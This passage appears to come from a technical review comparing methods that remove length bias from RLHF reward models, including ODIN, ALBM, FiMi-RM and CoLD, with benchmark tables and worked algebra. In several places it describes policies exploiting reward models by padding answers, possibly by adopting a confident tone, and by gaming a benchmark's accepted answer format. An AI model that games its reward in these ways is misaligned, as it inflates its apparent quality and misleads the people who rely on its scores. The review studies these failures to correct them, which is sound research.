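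They suggest that ODIN outperforms the penalty because a penalty can remove only a linear trend, whereas ODIN also eliminated the rank correlations. But a score that peaks at medium length can have zero correlation on all three measures and still depend heavily on length. Li and colleagues likewise object that methods based on the Pearson correlation miss non-linear dependence.

### Adding length back for some prompts

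Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that corrections like ODIN go too far because they treat length the same way for every prompt. They say someone who asks for an explanation "like I'm five" usually wants detail, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a direct answer.

Their method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), has a quality head and a length head like ODIN's, plus a third head called the prompt analyser. The analyser reads only the prompt and outputs a weight w(x) for the length score. The reward is

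r(x, y) = r_Q(x, y) + w(x) · r_L(x, y).

The developer keeps all three heads after training. The weight w(x) sets how much extra length affects the reward for a given prompt. It depends only on the prompt, but it doesn't cancel in a comparison of two answers because it multiplies a length score that differs between them.

All three heads train together. The ranking loss applies to the combined reward, and the length and orthogonality losses are the same as ODIN's. Bu and colleagues add a loss that trains the quality head and the length head to each predict the annotator's choice, whereas ODIN trains only their sum to predict it. This should stop the quality head from depending on the length head to capture part of a response's quality. It also pushes the quality head to use length, which the length loss then has to counteract.

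They trained reward models on WebGPT with Vicuna-7B as the base, and compared ALBM with ODIN and with Singhal and colleagues' length-balanced data.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Rank correlation with length | Accuracy when the longer answer won | Accuracy when the shorter answer won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 80.6% | 35.8% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 55.7% | 62.8% |
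| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 54.9% | 61.0% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 69.5% | 53.5% |

ALBM was the only correction that didn't reduce accuracy. Its correlation with length was the closest to zero, but it was still 16 points more accurate when the annotator had chosen the longer answer than when they had chosen the shorter one. Bu and colleagues intended it to keep some preference for length, and the pooled correlation doesn't measure how much it kept. They call pairs "length-sensitive" if the annotator chose the longer answer and "length-neutral" if the annotator chose the shorter one, so the labels don't describe the kind of question.

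ALBM did less well in further tests. It was more accurate than the ordinary reward model on rm-static (65.1% against 63.4%), but 0.3 to 1.7 points less accurate on Stack and with two other base models. It was more accurate than ODIN and training on balanced data in each test.

The tests on rm-static and Stack also show that removing the correlation between reward and length on one dataset only partly removes it on another. The reward models were trained on WebGPT, where both methods brought the correlation close to zero. On rm-static it was 0.23 for ODIN and 0.32 for ALBM, compared with 0.66 for the ordinary model. On Stack it was 0.10 for ODIN, 0.20 for ALBM and 0.36 for the ordinary model.

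Bu and colleagues also measured how much each reward model relies on length in four categories of question, including cooking and legal advice. They lengthened the preferred answers and shortened the rejected ones, then did the reverse, and took the difference in accuracy between the two versions. ALBM's reliance on length followed the link between length and human ratings in each category more closely than the ordinary model's or ODIN's did.

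### Policies trained with ALBM and ODIN

Bu and colleagues then trained policies with PPO and had GPT-4o compare each one with the policy trained on the ordinary reward.

| Reward used in PPO | Average length (tokens) | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 198 | 16% | 50% |
| Ordinary | 261 | – | – |
| Balanced data | 125 | 25% | 45% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 31% |
| ALBM | 228 | 37% | 28% |

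ODIN narrowly lost to the ordinary reward, which seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' results. Lamparth and colleagues point out that Bu and colleagues compared policies at the same training step, not at the same length. ODIN's answers were 55 tokens shorter, which would count against them if GPT-4o favours long answers. The preference data also differed. ODIN lost on prompts where annotators had preferred the longer answer (26% wins, 40% losses) and won on the others (30% wins, 22% losses).

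Lamparth and colleagues also cite a 2026 test by Kim and colleagues, in which a policy trained with ODIN had a length-controlled win rate of 12.2%, compared with 19.0% for one trained with the ordinary reward. The starting model scored 17.0%, so that version of ODIN may not have trained properly. The two results leave ODIN's advantage over an uncorrected reward without firm independent support, though neither refutes the original experiments.

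ALBM won on both groups of prompts, but this result comes from a single run with no estimate of uncertainty. The benefit was smaller in an independent test. Li and colleagues trained two policies with an ALBM reward, and their averages across nine benchmarks were 0.6 and 0.8 points higher than with the open Skywork reward model.

The prompt analyser learns its weights from annotators' choices, which look the same whether a prompt needed detail or the annotators were merely impressed by length. More training would not remove this limitation. If the weight is too high for some kind of prompt, a policy can still gain reward by padding its answers to those prompts. The ALBM policy's answers were 15% longer than the starting model's, although some of that extra length may have been useful.

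### FiMi-RM: fitting a curve, then training against it

ODIN and the usual length penalty both target a linear relationship between length and reward. FiMi-RM, the staged method from *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, combines a post-hoc fit with joint training:

1. Train an ordinary reward model for 480 of the 938 training steps.
2. Freeze the reward model and train a small network to predict its scores from answer length alone, for 240 steps. The network has about 6,400 parameters, against 7 billion in the reward model.
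3. For the last 218 steps, switch between the two models every eight steps. The reward model trains on the Bradley-Terry loss plus |ρ(r, r̂)|, where r̂ is the network's prediction. The network then adjusts to the changed scores.

The second stage is post-hoc because it fits a curve to the scores of a frozen model, much as Huang and colleagues do with locally weighted regression. The third stage is joint training, in which FiMi-RM trains the reward model to make its scores uncorrelated with the curve instead of subtracting the curve from them. The finished reward model works without the network.

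Decorrelating the reward from a fitted curve is a stronger condition than decorrelating it from length itself. The function of length that correlates best with the reward is the average reward at each length. If that function has zero correlation with the reward, the average reward must be the same at every length, which also rules out a peak at medium length. This holds only if the network fits well, and every change to the reward model can make the old curve wrong, so training alternates between the two models. For the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, in some cases sloping slightly downwards.

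FiMi-RM was trained on 30,000 pairs from rm-static with two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. With Qwen, the ordinary reward model was 24 points more accurate when the longer answer was preferred than when the shorter one was. ODIN reduced this gap to 19 points and FiMi-RM to 8, while overall accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.8%. With Gemma, the gap fell from 33 points to 20 with ODIN and 3 with FiMi-RM, and overall accuracy rose by about a point with either method.

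They then used each reward model to select the best of 8 answers and to relabel 8,000 pairs for DPO. The table gives AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate against the starting model and, in brackets, the average answer length in characters.

| Reward model | Qwen, best-of-8 | Gemma, best-of-8 | Qwen, DPO | Gemma, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.3% (638) | 62.9% (756) | 58.6% (1,089) | 57.4% (1,135) |
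| Length penalty | 69.2% (620) | 62.7% (712) | 57.7% (980) | 57.8% (1,077) |
| ODIN | 71.4% (512) | 63.5% (684) | 58.9% (1,044) | 58.0% (905) |
| FiMi-RM | 72.6% (543) | 66.7% (534) | 62.2% (757) | 59.5% (773) |

FiMi-RM had the highest win rate in all four columns. In best-of-8 selection, ODIN mainly replaced long answers with medium-length ones, while FiMi-RM also chose more short answers. This is consistent with ODIN having removed a linear trend but left a preference for medium length.

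The largest gain came with GRPO, where the policy generates new answers throughout training. FiMi-RM raised the win rate from 58.8% to 67.4% and shortened answers from 1,285 to 999 characters. The researchers compared it only with the ordinary reward in the GRPO test, so it's unclear whether ODIN or a length penalty would have done as well.

The curve's shape seems to matter less than the method's rationale suggests. The full method gave Qwen a best-of-8 win rate of 72.6%. Replacing the network with a straight line kept most of the improvement, at 71.7%, but a polynomial did worse than no correction, at 67.1%. Training everything together in one stage gave 71.5%, and leaving the curve fixed in the third stage gave 71.2%. Except for the polynomial's, these differences from the full method are small, and the researchers report no uncertainty for them.

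FiMi-RM also trains faster than an ordinary reward model, in 32 minutes instead of 43, because updating the small network takes little compute. The total number of steps is the same, so the reward model gets only about 590 updates instead of 938. This may partly explain FiMi-RM's slightly lower accuracy with Qwen, although the researchers attribute it to the loss of length as a shortcut.

In all seven settings the researchers tried, FiMi-RM produced shorter answers and a higher length-controlled win rate. But Lamparth and colleagues note that the researchers didn't check whether the policies had started to exploit some other feature, such as a confident tone. The same is true of the experiments with ODIN and ALBM.

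### When a new bias turns up

Suppose a developer finds that a reward model corrected for length also favours bullet points. If the correction uses a separate component for each bias, the developer has to retrain the reward model, whereas a post-hoc adjustment only requires fitting another curve.

To correct for bullet points as well, a developer using ODIN would add a third head with its own correlation and orthogonality losses and retrain the whole reward model, because training shapes the shared features as well as the heads. ALBM would need the same changes, plus a second prompt-dependent weight if bullet points are welcome in some answers. With FiMi-RM, the developer could reuse the uncorrected reward model from the first stage and repeat only the other two stages, about half of the original training steps, with a curve for each feature. These extensions go beyond the published experiments,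 which cover only length. After any of these corrections, a policy already trained on the old reward would also need more training.

Li and colleagues tested removing two biases from a reward model at once. They added the phrase "Yes, you are right" to answers in 40% of their training pairs, putting it in the preferred answer 70% of the time, so that the reward model would learn to reward flattery. They then trained reward models with a separate estimator and penalty for each bias.

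| Reward model | Correlation with length | Accuracy on the flattery test | Accuracy on RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.481 | 83.6% | 67.3% |
| Corrected for length | 0.424 | – | 68.4% |
| Corrected for flattery | – | 88.0% | – |
| Corrected for both | 0.445 | 85.6% | 70.0% |

Correcting for both biases gave the best accuracy on RM-Bench, a general test of reward models, but each correction was weaker than when used alone. A developer who retrains a reward model to remove a new bias therefore needs to measure again the bias it corrected earlier.

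## What each method removes when longer answers really are better

If longer answers are better on average, post-hoc adjustment and joint training can both remove real quality along with the bias. The algebra below shows when this happens. Its numbers are invented, and its results hold only under the stated assumptions.

### A worked example

Let L be an answer's length, standardised to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose an answer's true quality is

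q = 0.3L + u,

where u is the part of quality that is independent of length. The reward model measures quality perfectly but adds a bonus for length:

r = q + 0.5L = 0.8L + u.

A straight line fitted to reward against length has a slope of 0.8, and subtracting it leaves u. This removes the 0.5L of bias, but also the 0.3L of real quality. This case violates the zero-margin assumption behind Huang and colleagues' method, which is that longer answers are no better on average.

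The table compares a long answer with two short ones.

| Answer | L | u | True quality | Raw reward | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Short, strong | −1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Short, weak | −1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

The raw reward ranks the long answer above both short answers, which is correct for the weak one but wrong for the strong one. Subtraction ranks both short answers above the long one, so it fixes the strong answer's ranking but gets the weak answer's wrong.

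For any pair with this difference in length, let d be the short answer's u minus the long answer's. The short answer is truly better if d is above 0.6. The raw reward scores the short answer higher only if d is above 1.6, so it misranks the pair when d is between 0.6 and 1.6. The adjusted reward scores the short answer higher whenever d is above 0, so it misranks the pair when d is between 0 and 0.6.

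Which error is more common depends on how much quality varies for reasons other than length. Suppose u is normally distributed and independent between the two answers. If its standard deviation is 1, the raw reward misranks 21% of these pairs and the adjusted reward misranks 16%. If its standard deviation is 0.5, the raw reward misranks 19% and the adjusted reward 30%. Subtraction can therefore reduce accuracy even when the bias is larger than the real effect of length.

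If a policy pads an answer by one standard deviation of length without improving it, the raw reward rises by 0.5, but the adjusted reward, q − 0.3L, falls by 0.3. Subtraction thus removes the incentive to pad, even where it makes the ranking of ordinary answers worse. But it also pushes the policy to cut useful material, because extra text raises the adjusted reward only if it adds more than 0.3 points of quality per standard deviation. Subtracting 0.5L from the raw reward instead would remove the incentive to pad while still giving useful text full credit for the quality it adds.

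### Why the preference data don't determine the split

The joint training loss depends only on the sum of the two experts' scores, so adding any function of length to one score and subtracting it from the other doesn't change the loss. If both experts are flexible enough to represent such functions, more preference data won't determine how to split the effect of length between them.

In the example, the two experts together learn 0.8L + u. If the bias expert learns aL, the main expert learns the remaining (0.8 − a)L + u, which equals q + (0.5 − a)L. The table shows four splits that fit the data equally well.

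| Bias expert | Main expert | Lead of strong short answer over long | Lead of weak short answer over long | Reward for padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8L + u | −0.8 | −1.2 | +0.5 |
| 0.5L | 0.3L + u | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 0.8L | u | +0.8 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| 1.0L | −0.2L + u | +1.2 | +0.8 | −0.5 |

Only the second row gives the true quality. The split has to come from something other than the fit, such as ODIN's correlation loss or the limits on Shen and colleagues' bias expert. Chen and colleagues justify the correlation loss by citing a proof that, for generative models, unsupervised learning can't separate underlying factors without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data.

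Statisticians face the same problem with semi-structured networks, which add an ordinary regression to a neural network so that people can interpret the regression's coefficients. *deepregression* (2021), which describes software for such models, uses data generated by y = 2x + noise. The model has a linear term in x and a network that also receives x. The linear term could contribute all of 2x, or it could contribute 0.5x and the network 1.5x.

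This can cause large errors. Rügamer (2023), in *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks*, ran simulations with true coefficients spread evenly between −2.5 and 2.5. Without a constraint on the split, the typical error in the estimated coefficients was usually above 1.5, larger than the average size of the coefficients. *A Functional Extension of Semi-Structured Networks* (2024) gives a motion-sensor example in which the network absorbed almost all of the linear effect. If the main expert absorbed the length effect in the same way, discarding the bias expert would remove almost none of it.

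### When the two approaches give the same reward

Suppose a reward model's total score T is the sum of a quality head Q, which the developer keeps, and a length head H, which the developer discards. Assume that:

1. The total score T is fixed, so training changes only how the heads divide it.
2. The length head is exactly linear in length, H = c + kL, with k above zero.
3. The quality head has zero correlation with length.

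The covariance of the total score with length is then

Cov(T, L) = Cov(Q, L) + k · Var(L) = k · Var(L),

so k = Cov(T, L) / Var(L). This is the slope of an ordinary regression of T on L. The quality head is T − c − kL, which is the residual from that regression plus a constant. Discarding the length head therefore ranks answers exactly as subtracting a fitted straight line from T would.

The second and third assumptions describe the minimum of ODIN's length loss. In the worked example, an ODIN model that reached this minimum with the total score unchanged would have a length head of 0.8L and a quality head of u. It would remove the same 0.3L of real quality that subtraction removes. If the total score fell with length, no split could satisfy both assumptions, because k would have to be negative, whereas the line fitted for subtraction can slope either way.

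A similar result holds when the length head can be any function of length. If the quality head must have the same average at every length, the length head must equal the average total score at each length, up to a constant. Huang and colleagues' method estimates and subtracts this curve. FiMi-RM also aims for a reward with the same average at every length, by training the reward model to be uncorrelated with a fitted curve.

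Semi-structured networks combine a regression with a neural network, and the two parts can be separated during training or afterwards. One method removes everything linear in the regression's variables from the network's output at each training step. *Semi-Structured Distributional Regression* (2020) proves that this makes the split unique. Rügamer instead trains the model without this constraint, then moves the linear part of the network's output into the regression. In his simulations, both methods generally recovered the coefficients well, although training with the constraint sometimes worked less well.

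The unconstrained models also predicted better. On data about aircraft wings, the larger networks had a mean squared error of 14 with separation after training and 113 with separation during training. An ordinary additive regression had an error of 119, so the constrained network added very little. Separation after training also had a lower error on three of the other five datasets and a similar error on the remaining two. These models use both parts to predict, whereas a length correction discards one, so the results are evidence about the difficulty of training, not the quality of the corrected reward.

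The split may be unique but still wrong, because both methods by definition assign the whole linear effect to the regression. In the worked example, they would assign all 0.8L to length, including the 0.3L that reflects quality.

### Why they differ in practice

Joint training can change the total score. ODIN's length loss, for example, also changes the features that both heads use. The model may learn to use other signs of quality, which it can't do when a correction is subtracted from finished scores, or it may lose information it needs. Li and colleagues found both effects when they varied the strength of their debiasing penalty. A weak penalty left the bias in place, a moderate one reduced it and gave the best accuracy on RewardBench, and a very strong one minimised the measured bias but caused a large drop in accuracy.

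The shape of the length component also affects what each method removes. ODIN's correlation loss targets a linear relationship with length, while local regression can fit a curve. Shen and colleagues' bias expert takes the answer itself as input, so it can absorb effects that no function of length can represent.

The two approaches may also estimate the length effect from different data. Suppose joint training has removed 0.8L, as in the example, but in a new set of answers quality rises by only 0.1 per standard deviation of length. If the reward model still adds a bonus of 0.5L, its uncorrected score on those answers is 0.6L + u. The jointly trained reward still subtracts 0.8L, so it becomes −0.2L + u and falls with length. A line fitted to the new answers would have a slope of 0.6, and subtracting it would leave u.

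Score shifts that depend only on the prompt can also change the result. For example, two answers to a trivia prompt might have lengths of −1.5 and −0.5, and two answers to an essay prompt might have lengths of 0.5 and 1.5. If every score is 0.8L, the scores are −1.2, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.2. Adding 1 to both trivia scores and subtracting 1 from both essay scores gives −0.2, 0.6, −0.6 and 0.2. The pooled correlation between score and length is then zero, but the longer answer to each prompt still scores 0.8 higher.

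Adding a separate constant to the rewards for each prompt changes neither the Bradley-Terry loss nor the optimal policy. A joint method that penalises the correlation between reward and length across all prompts could therefore satisfy its penalty by adjusting these constants, and keep the whole length bias. Subtracting a line fitted to the shifted scores would not help either, because the line's slope would be zero.

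### Partial regression

One solution is to fit a regression with a separate constant for each prompt. The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem explains what this does. Suppose a least-squares regression predicts reward from length and some other variables, W. The coefficient on length is the same as the result of these steps:

1. Regress length on W and keep the residuals, the part of length that W doesn't predict.
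2. Regress reward on W and keep those residuals.
3. Regress the residuals of reward on the residuals of length.

The final step is a partial regression. It measures how reward varies with the part of length that W leaves unexplained.

If W is a constant for each prompt, the residuals are the differences from each prompt's average. In the trivia and essay example, the lengths become −0.5 and 0.5 for each prompt, and the scores become −0.4 and 0.4. The slope is 0.8 both before and after the shifts. Differences between prompts therefore no longer affect the slope, but it still combines bias with any real advantage of longer answers to the same prompt.

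Separating those requires a measure of quality. In the worked example, r = q + 0.5L, so if W is the true quality q, the coefficient on length is exactly 0.5. Leaving quality out of the regression raises the coefficient to 0.8. The extra 0.3 is omitted-variable bias, which equals the effect of quality on reward (1) times the rise in quality per unit of length (0.3).

Errors in the quality labels distort the coefficient on length. If half of the variation in the labels among answers of equal length is random noise, the coefficient is 0.65, so the correction still removes some real quality. If the labellers favour longer answers and add 0.2L to their labels, the coefficient is 0.3, and subtracting 0.3L would leave the reward model with the labellers' bias.

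### Interventions and pairs of equal quality

Scores and lengths can't show how much of the 0.8 is bias. Quality could be u with a bias of 0.8L, or 0.3L + u with a bias of 0.5L, or 0.8L + u with no bias. All three produce the same scores. Annotators' choices don't help if the annotators have the same bias, because the preferences used for joint training are then the same in all three cases.

An intervention can distinguish the three cases by changing an answer's length without changing its quality. In the worked example, padding an answer by one standard deviation raises its reward by 0.5, all of it from bias. Fein and colleagues' maths test is an intervention of this kind. After they removed the length direction, the average within-prompt correlation between length and reward on new maths questions fell from 0.076 to 0.007 in absolute value. Accuracy when choosing the best of 64 answers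 rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. Maths suits this approach because anyone can check the answer. For open-ended questions, it is harder to be sure that a longer version is no better.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, put such pairs into the training data. They analyse DPO for a simplified policy whose implied reward is a weighted sum of features. Some features affect quality and others, like length in their framework, do not. Using a linear approximation, they prove that an irrelevant feature generally gets a non-zero weight if winners differ from losers in that feature on average, or if differences in the feature are correlated with differences in quality. Both conditions are properties of the population that the pairs come from, so adding more pairs from the same source doesn't remove the weight.

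The second case limits what balanced data can achieve. Even if the winners are not longer than the losers on average, length can still get weight through its correlation with quality. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its method, which cancels the average style difference between winners and losers. When style and factual content are correlated, the method relies on limiting how far training goes.

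Moya and colleagues' remedy, tie training, is to add pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in the irrelevant features, and to pick the winner of each pair at random. A model that relies on those features will be wrong on half of these pairs, so training reduces their weight. In a simple version of the theory, the weight falls to at most 37.5% of its original value, but not to zero, when a quarter of the pairs are ties and the average squared difference in the irrelevant features is five times as large in ties as in ordinary pairs.

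The researchers also tested tie training on a language model that chose between invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as lobby size only correlated with quality in the training data. When that correlation was reversed in the test data, accuracy was 64.2% with ordinary DPO and 86.7% with ties. Accuracy on data like the training set stayed at about 92%. They controlled which features mattered, which is rarely possible with real preference data.

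Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, note that a tie has no effect if the model already gives both answers the same implied reward. The strength of its effect is proportional to tanh(|m| / 2), where m is the difference between the two rewards, so it is 46% of the maximum at a difference of 1 and 96% at a difference of 4. Choosing the ties with the largest differences reduced reliance on irrelevant features about as much as choosing a larger number of ties at random.

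A tie label reflects the labeler's judgment that the two answers are equally good. If shortening an answer removed a useful explanation, labeling the pair a tie trains the model to ignore that explanation.

### What identifiability theorems guarantee

An identifiability theorem states when data are enough to recover a hidden quantity. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove two such theorems for reward models. They assume that hidden factors generate each prompt and answer, and they want to train the reward model only on the unbiased factors.

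The first theorem covers cases where the developer can measure the unwanted feature, such as length. If the factors related to that feature vary enough with it, the data determine the remaining, bias-free factors up to a reversible transformation. Two different values of the feature can be enough. Ng and colleagues define bias-free factors as those statistically independent of the unwanted feature. In the worked example, only u meets that definition, so the theorem guarantees recovery of u, not of the true quality 0.3L + u.

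The second theorem doesn't require measuring the unwanted feature. It uses several human labellers, whose ratings each depend on some of the hidden factors, and recovers the factors that all of them share. These are the bias-free factors only if every labeller uses all the bias-free factors and no biased factor influences every labeller. The theorem also assumes that ratings are linear in the factors and that the labellers' preferences differ enough. The method can in principle exclude a preference for long answers for their own sake if only some labellers have it, but can't separate it from quality if they all do.

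Ng and colleagues tested only the version in which the developer can measure the unwanted feature, and they built it from two small language models, BERT and GPT-2. In one experiment, a flattering phrase had usually accompanied the correct answer in training. The method's accuracy under the least favourable test conditions was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model. In the other, colour and size had been misleading clues to whether a shoe review was positive, and the accuracies were 60% and 31%. They did not test length, and in both experiments the unwanted feature had no real connection to the correct answer.

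## Experiments that compare the two approaches directly

Few studies test post-hoc and joint corrections on the same data and models. *CoLD* (July 2025) makes the widest comparison, covering two versions of Huang and colleagues' post-hoc method, two joint methods and a length penalty. Three later studies either omit one of the two approaches or use only a fixed penalty as the post-hoc correction.

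### Choosing among solutions to maths problems

The process reward models in *CoLD* give each step of a solution a score between 0 and 1, and the lowest step score becomes the solution's score. For each question, the reward model picks the highest-scoring of 16 solutions. *CoLD* measures how often the chosen solution is correct and how long it is.

Eight of the 16 solutions are originals, and the other eight are padded copies that the researchers made by repeating each step or having a DeepSeek model reword it at greater length. In a manual check of 300 reworded pairs, 95.3% kept their meaning. A reward model that picks the padded copy of a correct solution therefore usually loses no accuracy. Accuracy changes mainly when a correction makes the model pick a different underlying solution.

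The uncorrected reward model is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model trained on human-labelled steps. Three language models supplied the solutions. The table gives average accuracy on two sets of maths questions, MATH500 and GSM-Plus, with the average length of the chosen solutions in brackets.

| Correction | Type | Llama 3 70B | MetaMath 7B | MuggleMath 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.9% (440) | 48.2% (445) | 44.8% (350) |
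| Length penalty | Set by hand | 58.2% (398) | 48.4% (381) | 44.7% (328) |
| Local average | Post-hoc | 55.4% (467) | 44.8% (487) | 41.4% (385) |
| Locally weighted regression | Post-hoc | 54.3% (445) | 41.2% (431) | 37.1% (391) |
| Product of experts | Joint | 59.2% (369) | 46.3% (391) | 43.9% (320) |
| ALBM | Joint | 57.6% (480) | 43.8% (498) | 40.9% (418) |
| CoLD, reward model frozen | Post-hoc | 60.1% (315) | 49.2% (308) | 45.5% (284) |
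| CoLD | Joint | 61.5% (258) | 49.3% (308) | 45.9% (276) |

(The published average for locally weighted regression on Llama's solutions is 47.2%, but the two results behind it, 39.0% and 69.6%, average 54.3%.)

Huang and colleagues' two corrections reduced accuracy with all three sets of solutions. In five of the six cases they also selected longer solutions than the uncorrected model did, so they failed at their main purpose. One possible reason is that harder questions have longer steps and lower scores. A curve fitted to all questions together could then slope downwards, and subtracting it would raise the scores of long steps. This is a guess, because the researchers don't report which scores they fitted the curve to. The result is weak evidence about chat answers, for which Huang and colleagues designed the method.

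CoLD trains the reward model together with a 0.5-billion-parameter bias estimator, using correlation losses similar to ODIN's. The corrected score of a step is

(r − c) · s − α · length,

where r is the reward model's score, s is the estimator's output on a scale from 0 to 1, and c and α are constants set by hand.

The team that designed CoLD ran all the baselines and reports no tuning for them, but it tried several values of c and α for CoLD on the same questions used for the main results. The table uses α = 0.0001, the best of five values for all three sets of solutions. At α = 0.001, CoLD's accuracy would have been 47.9% for MetaMath and 44.4% for MuggleMath, slightly lower than with no correction.

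### The effect of joint training within CoLD

CoLD becomes a post-hoc adjustment if the developer freezes an ordinary reward model and trains only the estimator. Comparing this version with the full method comes closer to isolating the effect of joint training than comparing methods from different teams does. The researchers ran both versions with and without the length penalty.

| Version | Llama 3 70B | MetaMath 7B | MuggleMath 13B |
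|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model, no penalty | 58.2% (414) | 48.5% (438) | 44.5% (342) |
| Joint training, no penalty | 60.7% (366) | 48.8% (421) | 45.5% (330) |
| Frozen reward model, penalty | 60.1% (315) | 49.2% (308) | 45.5% (284) |
| Joint training, penalty | 61.5% (258) | 49.3% (308) | 45.9% (276) |

Joint training had higher average accuracy in all six comparisons, though only by 0.1 to 2.5 points. On MetaMath's solutions to MATH500, however, it lowered accuracy from 38.0% to 36.2% without the penalty and from 38.6% to 37.2% with it. The two versions also used different batch sizes and learning rates, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

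For MetaMath and MuggleMath, adding the penalty to the frozen reward model raised accuracy at least as much as joint training did and shortened the chosen solutions far more. A developer with a finished reward model could therefore get most of CoLD's benefit on these tests without retraining it. Training the estimator alone took about three hours on one consumer GPU, while joint training took about five hours on four data-centre GPUs.

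### The information-theoretic method

Li and colleagues' method, published in December 2025, penalises information in the reward model's hidden states about which answer is longer. They compared it with the product of experts, ALBM and InfoRM, which compresses the reward model's internal representation without targeting a particular bias. The only post-hoc baseline was a length penalty fixed at 0.001. They measured ranking accuracy, correlation with length and the behaviour of trained policies.

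On RM-Bench, the correlation between length and reward was 0.533 for a standard reward model and 0.468 for the corrected model, the lowest of the models tested. The change is modest, since length still accounted for 22% of the variation in reward (the squared correlation), down from 28%. The preferred answers in the training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones, so the remaining correlation may come partly from quality or from differences between prompts.

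They then trained two 8-billion-parameter Llama policies with PPO. One, Llama 3.1 Instruct, had already been preference-trained, and the other had only been instruction-tuned. The table gives the average score on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval. Li and colleagues give no AlpacaEval results for the penalty.

| Reward used in PPO | Benchmarks, Llama 3.1 Instruct | Benchmarks, instruction-tuned Llama 3 | AlpacaEval, Llama 3.1 Instruct | AlpacaEval, instruction-tuned Llama 3 |
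|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 62.8 | 55.7 | – | – |
| Skywork, no length correction | 63.3 | 56.9 | 13.2% | 3.9% |
| Length penalty | 61.4 | 56.5 | – | – |
| Product of experts | 63.1 | 57.9 | 11.4% | 3.3% |
| ALBM | 63.9 | 57.7 | 10.6% | 5.1% |
| InfoRM | 62.8 | 55.3 | 11.0% | 3.7% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 66.2 | 59.3 | 19.7% | 5.5% |

Their method came first in every column. The two older joint methods beat the penalty on the benchmarks but did not reliably beat the uncorrected Skywork reward model. On AlpacaEval, the product of experts did worse than Skywork with both policies, and ALBM did worse with one.

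Much of the gain with Llama 3.1 Instruct comes from TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, where the score rose from 32.6 to 55.9. PPO on general instructions is unlikely to have taught the model that many facts, so the policy may have started answering in a form that the test accepts. Without TriviaQA, the average gain over the starting policy falls from 3.4 points to 0.9. The policies trained with the penalty, the product of experts and ALBM then all score below the starting policy.

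On Arena-Hard, another set of difficult chat prompts, a large Qwen model judged the answers. The Llama 3.1 Instruct policy trained with the new reward won 54.3% of comparisons against the baseline and 41.9% against an early version of GPT-4. Its answers averaged 679 tokens, compared with 722 for the ALBM policy and 754 for the baseline, which makes it less likely that the judge was only rewarding length.

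Li and colleagues ran the baselines themselves. They chose the strength of their own debiasing penalty from seven values but used a single value for the length penalty. Their result therefore shows how the length penalty performed at one common setting, not how well a tuned penalty or a fitted curve would have done.

### Training on rewritten pairs

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, correct the training data instead of adding a bias component. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers to produce pairs with the same content at different lengths and pairs with different content at about the same length. They then fine-tuned reward models on about 412,000 pairs and compared their method with ODIN, which they rebuilt on the same 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model. They did not test a post-hoc correction, so the study compares two ways of training a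 reward model and doesn't show how subtracting a fitted effect afterwards compares with training with a bias model.

The test of ranking accuracy used Chatbot Arena votes in which people had preferred the much shorter answer. The uncorrected reward model agreed with 24.9% of these votes, ODIN with 46.3%, and the two fully fine-tuned models with 49.3% and 50.8%. Guessing would give 50%. On the first version of RewardBench, which also includes ordinary pairs, all the reward models averaged between 48% and 51%. The corrected models had lost the preference for long answers, but there was little sign in these tests that they had learned to recognise good ones.

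Although the new reward models scored close to chance on RewardBench, the policies trained on them with PPO had length-controlled win rates of 36.1% and 37.2%, nearly twice the rate with the uncorrected reward. The ODIN policy's answers were about as short, but it scored below the starting model, so brevity alone can't explain the gain. It is hard to see how reward models with such low accuracy produced such a large gain.

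### A newer test of the fitted curve

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares locally weighted regression and a fixed length penalty with the researchers' own post-hoc method. Their method finds neurons in the reward model whose activity tracks length or one of four other surface features, and sets them to their median values. The researchers tuned this method on 500 RewardBench examples but ran the other two methods at their published settings. They did not test any method that trains the reward model jointly with a bias model.

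Their RM-Bench results can be compared with those of Li and colleagues. In the benchmark's easy pairs, the better answer has the more elaborate style, and in the hard pairs it has the plainer one. A reward model that ignored style should do about equally well on both. Shinoda and colleagues corrected the reward models FsfairX and GRM.

| Reward model and correction | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
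| GRM, none | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM, length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM, fitted curve | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| FsfairX, none | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX, fitted curve | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| ALBM | 90.3% | 47.9% | 67.4% |
| Li and colleagues, chosen strength | 88.9% | 47.9% | 69.4% |
| Li and colleagues, ten times as strong | 74.9% | 64.4% | 70.2% |

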